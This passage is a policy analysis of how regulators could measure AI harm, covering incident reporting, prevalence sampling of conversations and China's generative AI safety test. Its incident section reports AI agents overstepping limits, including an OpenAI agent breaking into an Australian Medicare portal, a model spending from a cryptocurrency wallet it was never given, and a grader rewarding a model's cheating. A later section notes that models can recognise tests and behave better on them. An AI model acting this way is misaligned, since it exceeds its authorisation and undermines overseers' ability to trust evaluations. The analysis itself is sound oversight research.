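A company can lower R by having fewer incidents or by noticing fewer of them, and the second is usually cheaper. R can also rise when safety improves. If the first company raised its detection rate to 80% and used what it learned to halve its true incidents, its reports would double from 20 to 40. The second company would have to cut its true incidents by three-quarters, to 25 per billion, to match the 20 that the first company originally reported with its lower detection rate.

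Detection rates are hard to know, but automated monitoring clearly misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These were service faults, which are probably easier to spot than a harm that develops in a user's life weeks later.

A regulator could correct for detection if it could estimate d. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching a sample twice and seeing how many animals turn up both times, and the same method works for incidents. Suppose a company's monitors find 20 incidents, an independent auditor searching the same logs finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The company found 10 of the auditor's 50, so its detection rate is about 20% and the true total is about 100:

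$$T \approx \frac{20 \times 50}{10} = 100$$

The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. An auditor could also plant simulated incidents in the company's logs and see how many the monitors catch, although this tests only the kinds of incident the auditor thinks of. Both checks would require access to logs that may contain private conversations.

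### OpenAI's 19 disclosed incidents

OpenAI's recent disclosures show how much an incident count can depend on when a company starts looking. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) in the magazine Fortune. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they dated from January to October 6, but that most happened in May or June and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

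The four incidents that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, which OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment.

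These reports are useful for more than counting incidents. In the hospital case, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether its actions were ethical, and the automated grader still marked some of its responses correct. If a grader rewards successful cheating during training, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. Other developers who use automated graders could learn from the case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally that incident reporting can reveal new sources of risk without a regulator having to name the harms in advance.

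The figure of 19 is a poor measure of safety, though. OpenAI found many of the incidents by reviewing old records, so a count made in July would have been far lower than one made in October for the same months. Its incidents are cases of misalignment, in which a model did something its developer had not authorized and would not have wanted, and many might not meet the European or Californian definition. The count also depends on what a company discloses, so a competitor that published nothing would have a count of zero.

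According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it wrote that "it's past time" to define one.

The Australian breach has the clearest timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

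- **June 19:** An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **August 12:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public.
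- **September 11:** The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency of the breach. Nobody at OpenAI had recorded it for the first 54 days, so a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery would have applied only to the remaining 29. OpenAI would have missed that deadline by two weeks.

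A definition of "serious" based only on realized harm would probably exclude this breach, even though it changed national policy. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and Australia's prime minister called the direct implications minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he also called the incident "completely unacceptable" and that the government now plans a dedicated AI regulator.

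### Protecting the people who report

Aviation has dealt with the reporting paradox by making it safe to report. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

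Reporting can become fairly complete in these conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, so if one person fails to report an incident, someone else may still do so. Bird strikes are also an easy case because they often leave physical evidence and are rarely anyone's fault.

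LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI companies. European law already provides part of this protection, because reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

A safe harbour would not protect a company from a penalty based on the yearly count. It protects the reporter from punishment for the incident in the report, but the report still counts toward the company's limit. If the limit is ten, the eleventh report triggers the fine, even if the regulator has promised not to punish any of the eleven incidents. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries combine learning with penalties, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. They suggest that a government that wants both could set up separate systems.

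A government could try to keep the limit and punish concealment more heavily. Suppose each incident above the limit costs a company a fine of F, and each concealed incident costs G if outsiders find it, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about money will report when

$$F < q \times G$$

If outsiders find one concealed incident in ten, the fine for concealment has to be more than ten times the fine for exceeding the limit to deter concealment. That fine would affect only incidents the company already knows about, and a larger one might encourage companies to avoid finding them. LawAI therefore recommends a legal duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

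Penalizing late reporting and poor detection makes more sense than penalizing the number of incidents. Australia's planned regulator could fine companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. A government could also set measurable targets for the reporting system, such as notifying victims within five days of discovery or catching at least 80% of the incidents an auditor plants. These targets would not measure harm, but a company could meet them only by looking harder for incidents.

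A limit on incidents could still work for events that outsiders discover without the company's help, such as deaths, or intrusions that the victim detects. A company gains less from ignoring events that others will count anyway, as they do road deaths. But outside records of a harm rarely show whether AI was involved.

### A ceiling on a national total

A government could avoid relying on company reports by setting a limit on the national total of some harm that AI makes worse, such as data breaches or money lost to fraud. Victims report these harms, so an AI company could not improve the figures by monitoring its products less carefully.

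Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Japanese law requires organizations to report such breaches whatever the cause, so the count does not depend on anyone recognizing AI's involvement. Some victims never notice a breach, but a rise this large is very unlikely to be chance.

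Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. At the spring rate, the regulator would have expected at most about 107 reports in 16 days. If AI caused the whole increase, it would account for at least 87% of the October total. But the increase could have other causes, such as a flaw in widely used software, which can expose hundreds of organisations at once, and all may report in the same week. Also in October, several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. If criminals then exploited such a flaw by hand, it would be debatable whether AI had caused the breach.

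Fraud has a similar problem, except that AI may increase the size of losses as well as their number. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped criminals carry out. A national fraud total would include all of that money, but a good forger might have stolen some of it without AI.

### Estimating AI's share

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many deaths from lung cancer are due to smoking, since some smokers would have developed the disease anyway. The quantity they estimate is the attributable share, the part of a total that would not have happened without the cause. For data breaches it is

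$$A = p \times \frac{r-1}{r}$$

Here p is the share of breaches in which the attacker used AI, and r is how many times more breaches an attacker causes with AI than the same attacker would cause without it.

Imagine 100 criminal groups of equal skill. Sixty work without AI and cause one breach each. Forty use AI and cause five each. There are 260 breaches, and AI was involved in 200 of them, or 77%. But without AI those 40 groups would still have caused 40 breaches, so AI added 160. Its attributable share is 62%:

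$$A = 0.77 \times \frac{5-1}{5} \approx 0.62$$

The result depends heavily on r. If AI was involved in the same 77% of breaches but made attackers only 1.5 times as productive, it would have caused about 26% of breaches. So even if most attacks now involve AI, it could have caused only a minority of them.

To estimate p, a regulator could investigate a random sample of breaches in depth. The sample should be random because the cases that reach the news are likely to be those where AI's role was obvious. Investigators would look for signs of AI in the attacker's tools and speed, and AI companies could search their logs for matching activity. The estimate of p would probably be too low, because an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private computers would leave no logs with any company.

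Estimating r is harder because the groups that adopt AI may also be the most skilled or ambitious. Such groups would cause more breaches even without AI, so simply comparing them with other groups would overstate AI's effect. A regulator could compare the same groups before and after they started using AI, or look for a sudden change when a company released a model or blocked a type of misuse. Experiments that randomly give some security testers access to AI would avoid this bias, but the results might not apply to criminals.

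The same ratio can be applied to individual cases. If r is above 2, more than half of the breaches involving AI would not have happened without it, so any one of them was more likely than not due to AI if nothing else is known about it. That resembles the standard of proof in many civil courts. The ratio doesn't show which breaches AI caused, so to identify them investigators need details of each event, including the agent's activity logs, the tools it could use and the instructions it received. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agent was responsible for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had such records. In an ordinary criminal attack, the attacker has most of these records.

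An attributable share also covers AI as a whole. Dividing it among developers would require knowing which model each attacker used, and many attackers may use several. A national ceiling therefore couldn't show that any one company had broken the rules. It could commit the government, rather than any company, to act, as American states' road-death targets do.

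## The share of conversations that show signs of harm

Prevalence is the share of all conversations, outputs or users in which a defined harm or warning sign appears. A company can estimate it by checking a random sample of conversations, without relying on anyone to notice and report incidents. This avoids much of the reporting paradox that distorts yearly incident counts. The estimate still depends on how the company defines a warning sign and how accurately it checks for one.

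### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

The best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They estimate how many people show signs of three problems while using ChatGPT in a given week:

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
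| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's chief executive had announced the total of 800 million earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs.

The definitions differ even within a row. For suicide, the user figure covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Emotional reliance means roughly an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI wrote these definitions and had outside clinicians review them. It warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change.

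A weekly share is also a poor guide to the share over a whole year. If 0.15% of people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT answered these users badly, but published only the change. The rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards was 65% lower than with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for psychosis and for suicide, and about 80% lower for emotional reliance. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than 9%, which ABC7 News took to be how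 often ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis services.

Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any ceiling on undesirable answers can be.

### Later figures

OpenAI's later figures mostly cover its models' replies. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts that 0.02% of the model's replies will break OpenAI's mental health rules, down from 0.03% for the previous model. To make the forecast, OpenAI took real conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and graded the new replies automatically.

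Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations. They looked at types of bad behaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where they could compare the simulation with tests built from difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the tests 54%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in the predicted rate. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

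Scores on difficult conversations can move differently from results in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that the self-harm score on simulated conversations fell from 0.967 to 0.901, but that live measurements showed no increase in bad answers. Live measurements can also be imprecise, because bad answers are so rare that early trials give what OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls "wide error bars".

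*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers and their colleagues, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and rated roughly 1 in 1,300 (about 0.08%) as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users, because it covers a different harm and counts conversations rather than users.

### Distress, bad answers and injuries

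These figures are easier to interpret as three separate rates:

- **Distress rate:** the share of users who show a warning sign.
- **Bad-answer rate:** the share of conversations with those users in which the chatbot breaks a stated standard.
- **Injury rate:** deaths, hospital admissions or other injuries per user-year.

The distress rate mainly reflects who uses the product, so a ceiling would give companies a reason to turn away people in crisis.

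The injury rate matters most to a government, but it is the hardest to interpret. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. A count of suicides among users would therefore mean little without the rate among similar non-users.

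The bad-answer rate is the one a government could fairly cap, because a company controls its model's answers and usually has a record of them. A rule might allow bad answers in at most 1% of conversations with clear signs of suicidal intent. The denominator should include only those conversations, because unrelated ones would dilute the rate. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 1,000 show signs of suicidal intent, and 50 of those get a bad answer. The rate is 5%. If the company attracts another million conversations about homework, the share of all conversations with a bad answer halves, but the rate among conversations with signs of suicidal intent is still 5%.

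The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, already applies a standard of this kind. It tested ChatGPT's new teen mode with a pass mark of 95% for the most severe harms. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. The institute wrote the prompts itself, so this is not the rate of missed referrals in real teenagers' conversations. The institute also found that parents' alerts failed on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI replied that many of the tests had probably ended before the parental controls became active, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The institute said that some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to be active.

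California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to report, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. This count is less useful than the share of conversations that show signs of harm, because it will rise if more users are in distress but also if a chatbot gets better at detecting distress.

### What the lawsuits over deaths can show

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI intentionally weakened its safeguards before his death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

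The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Those flags would count him in the distress rate, but they show only that he was in danger. The two sides disagree more about ChatGPT's replies. The family says some encouraged him, while OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both could be true, and reviewers with the full transcript and a written standard could judge each reply. But a bad reply would not prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

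A chatbot might also contribute to a death without giving a bad answer. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Even if every reply had met a written standard, the chatbot might have taken the place of someone who could have stepped in. She also had anxiety and depression, so her death could have had several causes.

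Counting lawsuits would not measure harm reliably, because the number depends on which families sue, and many cases end without a ruling on whether the AI caused the harm. For example, in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

Medical records are a better place to look for injuries, though the evidence is still thin. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may be most dangerous at that stage, but some of these patients would have become ill anyway. Transcripts can show what the chatbots did. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs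 of delusional users. Because the researchers studied people who were already delusional, their result doesn't show how common such conversations are.

### The precedent in social media

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. YouTube's violative view rate, which it introduced in 2021, is the share of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. Human reviewers check a random sample of videos, so the rate includes violations that YouTube's automated systems missed. For the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%, down from 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier.

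Meta uses a similar method for Facebook. It estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020, and about 0.02% by the end of 2021. For some rare violations, it samples more heavily where a violation is more likely, then weights the results to represent all views.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents with an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook answered that hate speech was only about 0.05% of views. Both figures can be true, because a company can leave most hateful posts up and hate speech will still be a small share of views if few people see those posts.

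The accounting firm EY audited part of this work and concluded in 2022 that Meta had calculated its published figures fairly. But EY judged the figures against Meta's own criteria, and such an audit does not assess whether the rules cover the right content. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its rules on hate speech, so some posts that would previously have counted as violations no longer did.

Critics object that the companies write the rules, choose the reviewers and assess their own results. In 2019 a panel of academics convened by Facebook broadly supported the company's measure but asked the company to publish how accurate its reviewers were. Critics also say that a global average can hide much worse results in some countries or languages, and that a small percentage can represent a large number of people. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth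 AI Safety Institute. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, their number would have grown from 1.2 million to 1.5 million.

Outsiders can judge whether a YouTube video breaks the rules, but they cannot see private chats. OpenAI has also explained little about its tests. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's benchmark contains.

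### Why rare harms are hard to count

Companies usually need an automated classifier to search millions of conversations. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag.

Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, but also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged conversations are harmful. A company that used the flagged share as its rate of harm would report 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate.

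Epidemiologists have the same problem when they test for a rare disease, and they correct for it. If p is the true share and q is the flagged share, then

$$q = \text{Se} \times p + (1-\text{Sp}) \times (1-p)$$

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1} = \frac{0.01089 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00089}{0.89} = 0.001$$

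This recovers the true 0.1%, but only because the specificity is exactly right. The estimate changes a great deal if the regulator gets it slightly wrong:

| Specificity the regulator assumes | Estimated share of harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01%, which is impossible |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would only raise the estimate to 0.11%.

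A regulator would have to run the classifier on about 3.8 million conversations that it already knew were harmless to measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. Having people read about 384,000 random conversations would be easier and would estimate the 0.1% directly and just as precisely, if the readers made no mistakes.

Combining the two methods takes far less reading. Reviewers could read 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and find about 83 harmful ones, which implies about 900 among all those flagged. They could then read 10,000 unflagged conversations to look for missed cases. If they found none, the rule of three would put the number of missed cases at no more than about 300. The resulting estimate is too rough to enforce a tight ceiling, but it would reveal whether a company's figure was wrong by a factor of ten.

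Reviewers should also check unflagged conversations. A chatbot that fails to recognise someone's distress is likely to answer badly, and a classifier may miss the same signs. A bad-answer rate based only on flagged conversations would then be too low. Some signs also can't be seen in a single chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a message can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation.

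OpenAI acknowledges the disease-testing problem, but its October 2025 post does not give its detector's sensitivity or specificity. The forecast of 0.02% for bad mental health replies is just as hard to interpret. It is twice the share of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, which was 0.01%. The two samples differ, and the newer category may be wider, since OpenAI's mental health tests also cover isolated delusions. False alarms could also explain the higher figure, because a grader with 99.98% specificity would flag 0.02% of replies even if they were all good.

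A change in the share of harmful conversations is easier to measure than the share itself if the classifier stays the same, because most of the false alarms cancel out. But a large change can look small. If harmful conversations in the example fell by half, the flagged share would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%.

### How a company could lower its rate

The easiest way for a company to meet a target without reducing harm is to change what it counts. It could drop implicit signs of suicidal intent from its definition, or raise the score at which its classifier flags a conversation. It could also add many mild cases to the at-risk group, which would lower the share of bad answers because a chatbot probably handles mild cases well. A government would therefore have to keep the definition and the grading method the same for the whole period.

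Even an honest company often changes how it measures harm. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 50% on emotional reliance. Two weeks later, an OpenAI table gave the same model 68.8%, so the test or the grading must have changed.

Emotional reliance would be especially easy for companies to define too narrowly, because they want people to use their products often. Platformer, a technology newsletter, observes that OpenAI will try to reduce unhealthy attachment among some users while it works to make everyone depend on ChatGPT more. OpenAI itself decides which dependence counts as unhealthy attachment.

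A company could also push distressed users to less careful products by closing their accounts or having the chatbot refuse to talk about suicide. To discourage this, the standard could count an abrupt refusal as a bad answer, and a regulator could track how many at-risk users leave.

### Privacy and comparisons between companies

To check a bad-answer rate, someone has to read conversations in which people describe personal crises. OpenAI removes identifying details and samples only users who let it use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. People in crisis may be more likely to opt out of data sharing or use Temporary Chats, so the sample could miss many of the conversations that matter most.

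A government could require companies to let approved clinicians read a random sample of conversations on company systems, and to publish only totals. This would still be an intrusion and would take a lot of staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

Fair comparisons are also difficult because companies have different users. In a Pew survey of American teenagers, 59% said they used ChatGPT, 23% used Google's Gemini and 3% used Anthropic's Claude, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. Two companies could have very different distress rates even if their models behaved identically. Bad-answer rates depend less on who the users are, but one company's users may still have longer or harder conversations than another's.

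Replaying the same conversations through every model would remove that difference. OpenAI tried a version of this with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection, and the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator would need to replace the conversations regularly, because developers could train their models to pass a fixed test set.

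Replay would also help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't see conversations on other people's computers, so they can't report how many users are in distress or how often the model answers them badly. A regulator could measure how such a model responds to the replayed conversations, but the result wouldn't apply to versions that users have retrained or given different instructions. Companies that host the model or build apps on it have usage records and could meet the same ceiling as OpenAI. Nobody has the records to calculate a rate for people who run it privately.

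## Pass rates on China's generative AI safety test

China tests public chatbots on prepared questions, which can be done without reading people's private conversations. At least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable for it to pass. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate. China's pass mark comes closest to being an exception, but it limits failures on a test, which are a proxy for harm in use.

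The test comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, contains nearly the same test. It is a full national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, and took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, which run or supply services of the kind the standard covers, helped draft it.

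### What the test requires

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or region | 50 |
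| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of specialized services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. It also builds two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs, gender and health. An assessor then draws random samples:

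| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

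The 2024 document required two separate software checks, one using a list of at least 10,000 keywords and one using a classifier. The 2025 standard combines them. Both versions also set limits for training data. For example, people must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable.

Some of the 31 risks are political and make the test a tool of censorship. An accurate answer about Chinese history could fail because it harms the national image, so a score of 90% does not mean that 90% of the answers are safe in the ordinary sense. Another government could keep the sampling rules but replace the political risks with others, such as help with biological weapons or malware, which TC260 tells companies to watch for but does not list among the 31.

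### Legal force

The 2025 standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates. Its legal force comes from the binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as setting a clear standard for this assessment. Companies submit the assessment report when they file a service with the authorities. The 2025 standard also supports filing, and mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

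A company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does its own, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including its legal representative, although one person may sign in two roles. Signing gives senior managers a personal reason to care about the result, but the company is still judging its own work.

A score below the required pass rate does not automatically keep a product off the market. Under the 2024 rules, a company that fails a requirement reports that it "does not conform" and explains why. It can argue that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later. The overall conclusion is then that the company partially meets the requirements. The rules do not specify what the authorities must do with such a report, and they set no fine for a low score.

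There is little public evidence of how strictly officials apply the marks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its translation of the 2025 standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, with a warning that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. CSET cites fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. The 2025 version moved the two refusal limits into an appendix "for reference" and kept only the 90% mark in the main text.

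### The margin of error

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to measure a pass rate near 90% fairly well. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}}\approx0.019$$

or about two percentage points. A model that scores exactly 90% could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 88% to 92%. Here the true rate means the share of acceptable answers the model would give to a very large bank of similar questions. Chance matters mainly for models close to the mark:

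| True pass rate | Chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A company that runs its own test can take advantage of this by drawing repeated samples. If its model has a true rate of 89%, the chance that at least one of five independent samples will pass is about 60%. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself. It could also require a score of about 91.6%, which a model with a true rate below 90% would reach less than 5% of the time.

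Grading errors can matter more than sample size. Suppose 13% of a model's answers are bad and the grading software misses a quarter of them. The software flags only 9.75% of the answers, so the model scores 90.25% and passes the 90% threshold, when accurate grading would have failed it at 87%. A larger sample would not correct this. For training data, the Chinese standard requires a higher pass rate when software does the checking (98%) than when people do (96%), which may be meant to allow for what software misses. For answers, it requires 90% in both cases.

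Scores are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own questions. A company that writes hard questions will get a lower score than one that writes easy ones, even if their models are equally safe, much as in the reporting paradox. A clear advantage of tests over incident counts is that everyone knows which model gave the bad answer.

### From test answers to harm in use

Even a perfectly measured pass rate says little about how much harm a chatbot does. Let f_i be the share of questions about risk i that the model answers badly. If t_i is that risk's share of the test, the overall failure rate is

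$$F=\sum_i t_i f_i$$

The harm per conversation in real use is closer to

$$H=\sum_i w_i f_i s_i$$

where w_i is the share of real conversations that raise risk i, and s_i is the average harm from a bad answer. F and H share only the f_i, and even those may differ, because real users may ask easier or harder questions than the test contains.

Imagine a test with 980 questions that might draw out a mildly offensive remark and 20 that might draw out dangerous medical advice. Suppose that a million real conversations include 1,000 questions of each type, and that each model fails at the same rate in use as on the test:

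| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild questions failed, out of 980 | 98 | 0 |
| Dangerous questions failed, out of 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 90.2% | 99.0% |
| Offensive remarks per million conversations | 100 | 0 |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations | 0 | 500 |

Model B has a much better score, but most people would rather their relatives used Model A.

A model can score highly on the Chinese question bank while failing every question about one risk. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can assign the other 870 to whichever risks it likes. Only 20 of the 2,000 have to test for answers that endanger someone's physical or mental health, and a model that failed all 20 could still score 99%. The separate refusal test may not catch this failure, because it has to cover only the first two groups of risks, and health is in the fourth.

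A regulator could set a separate pass mark for each risk, stricter for the most serious ones. By the rule of three, a model would have to answer about 300 questions on a risk without failing to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. Testing all 31 risks this way would take about 9,300 questions. A limit of 0.1% would require about 93,000, which would be practical to grade with software but expensive to grade with paid staff.

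Separate marks would correct for severity but not for how often each question comes up. If one in 1,000 real conversations raised a question like those in the test, a service with 100 million conversations a day and a 10% failure rate would give 10,000 bad answers a day. If such questions were ten times rarer, it would give 1,000. A company can learn how common they are only by sampling real use, as OpenAI does for signs of distress.

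### Training to the test

The 2025 standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the test procedure doesn't keep the training questions out of the final test. A model that gives acceptable answers to 80% of new questions, but has learned acceptable answers to half of the test, would score 100% on that half and 80% on the rest, or 90% overall.

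Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones, and the company writes both sets. A secret question bank held by the regulator would be a stronger defence, though some models can recognize that they are being tested and behave better.

A model can learn to avoid the listed keywords without changing what it tells people, and a keyword check would then pass its answers. The check could also fail a good answer that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive. The human-reviewed sample is the main protection against both mistakes, because a reader can judge what an answer means.

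A company might also add a filter that blocks bad answers before users see them. The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the filter should not raise the score. This makes the test harder to game, but it also means the score can understate the safety of a finished product whose filter reliably stops dangerous answers.

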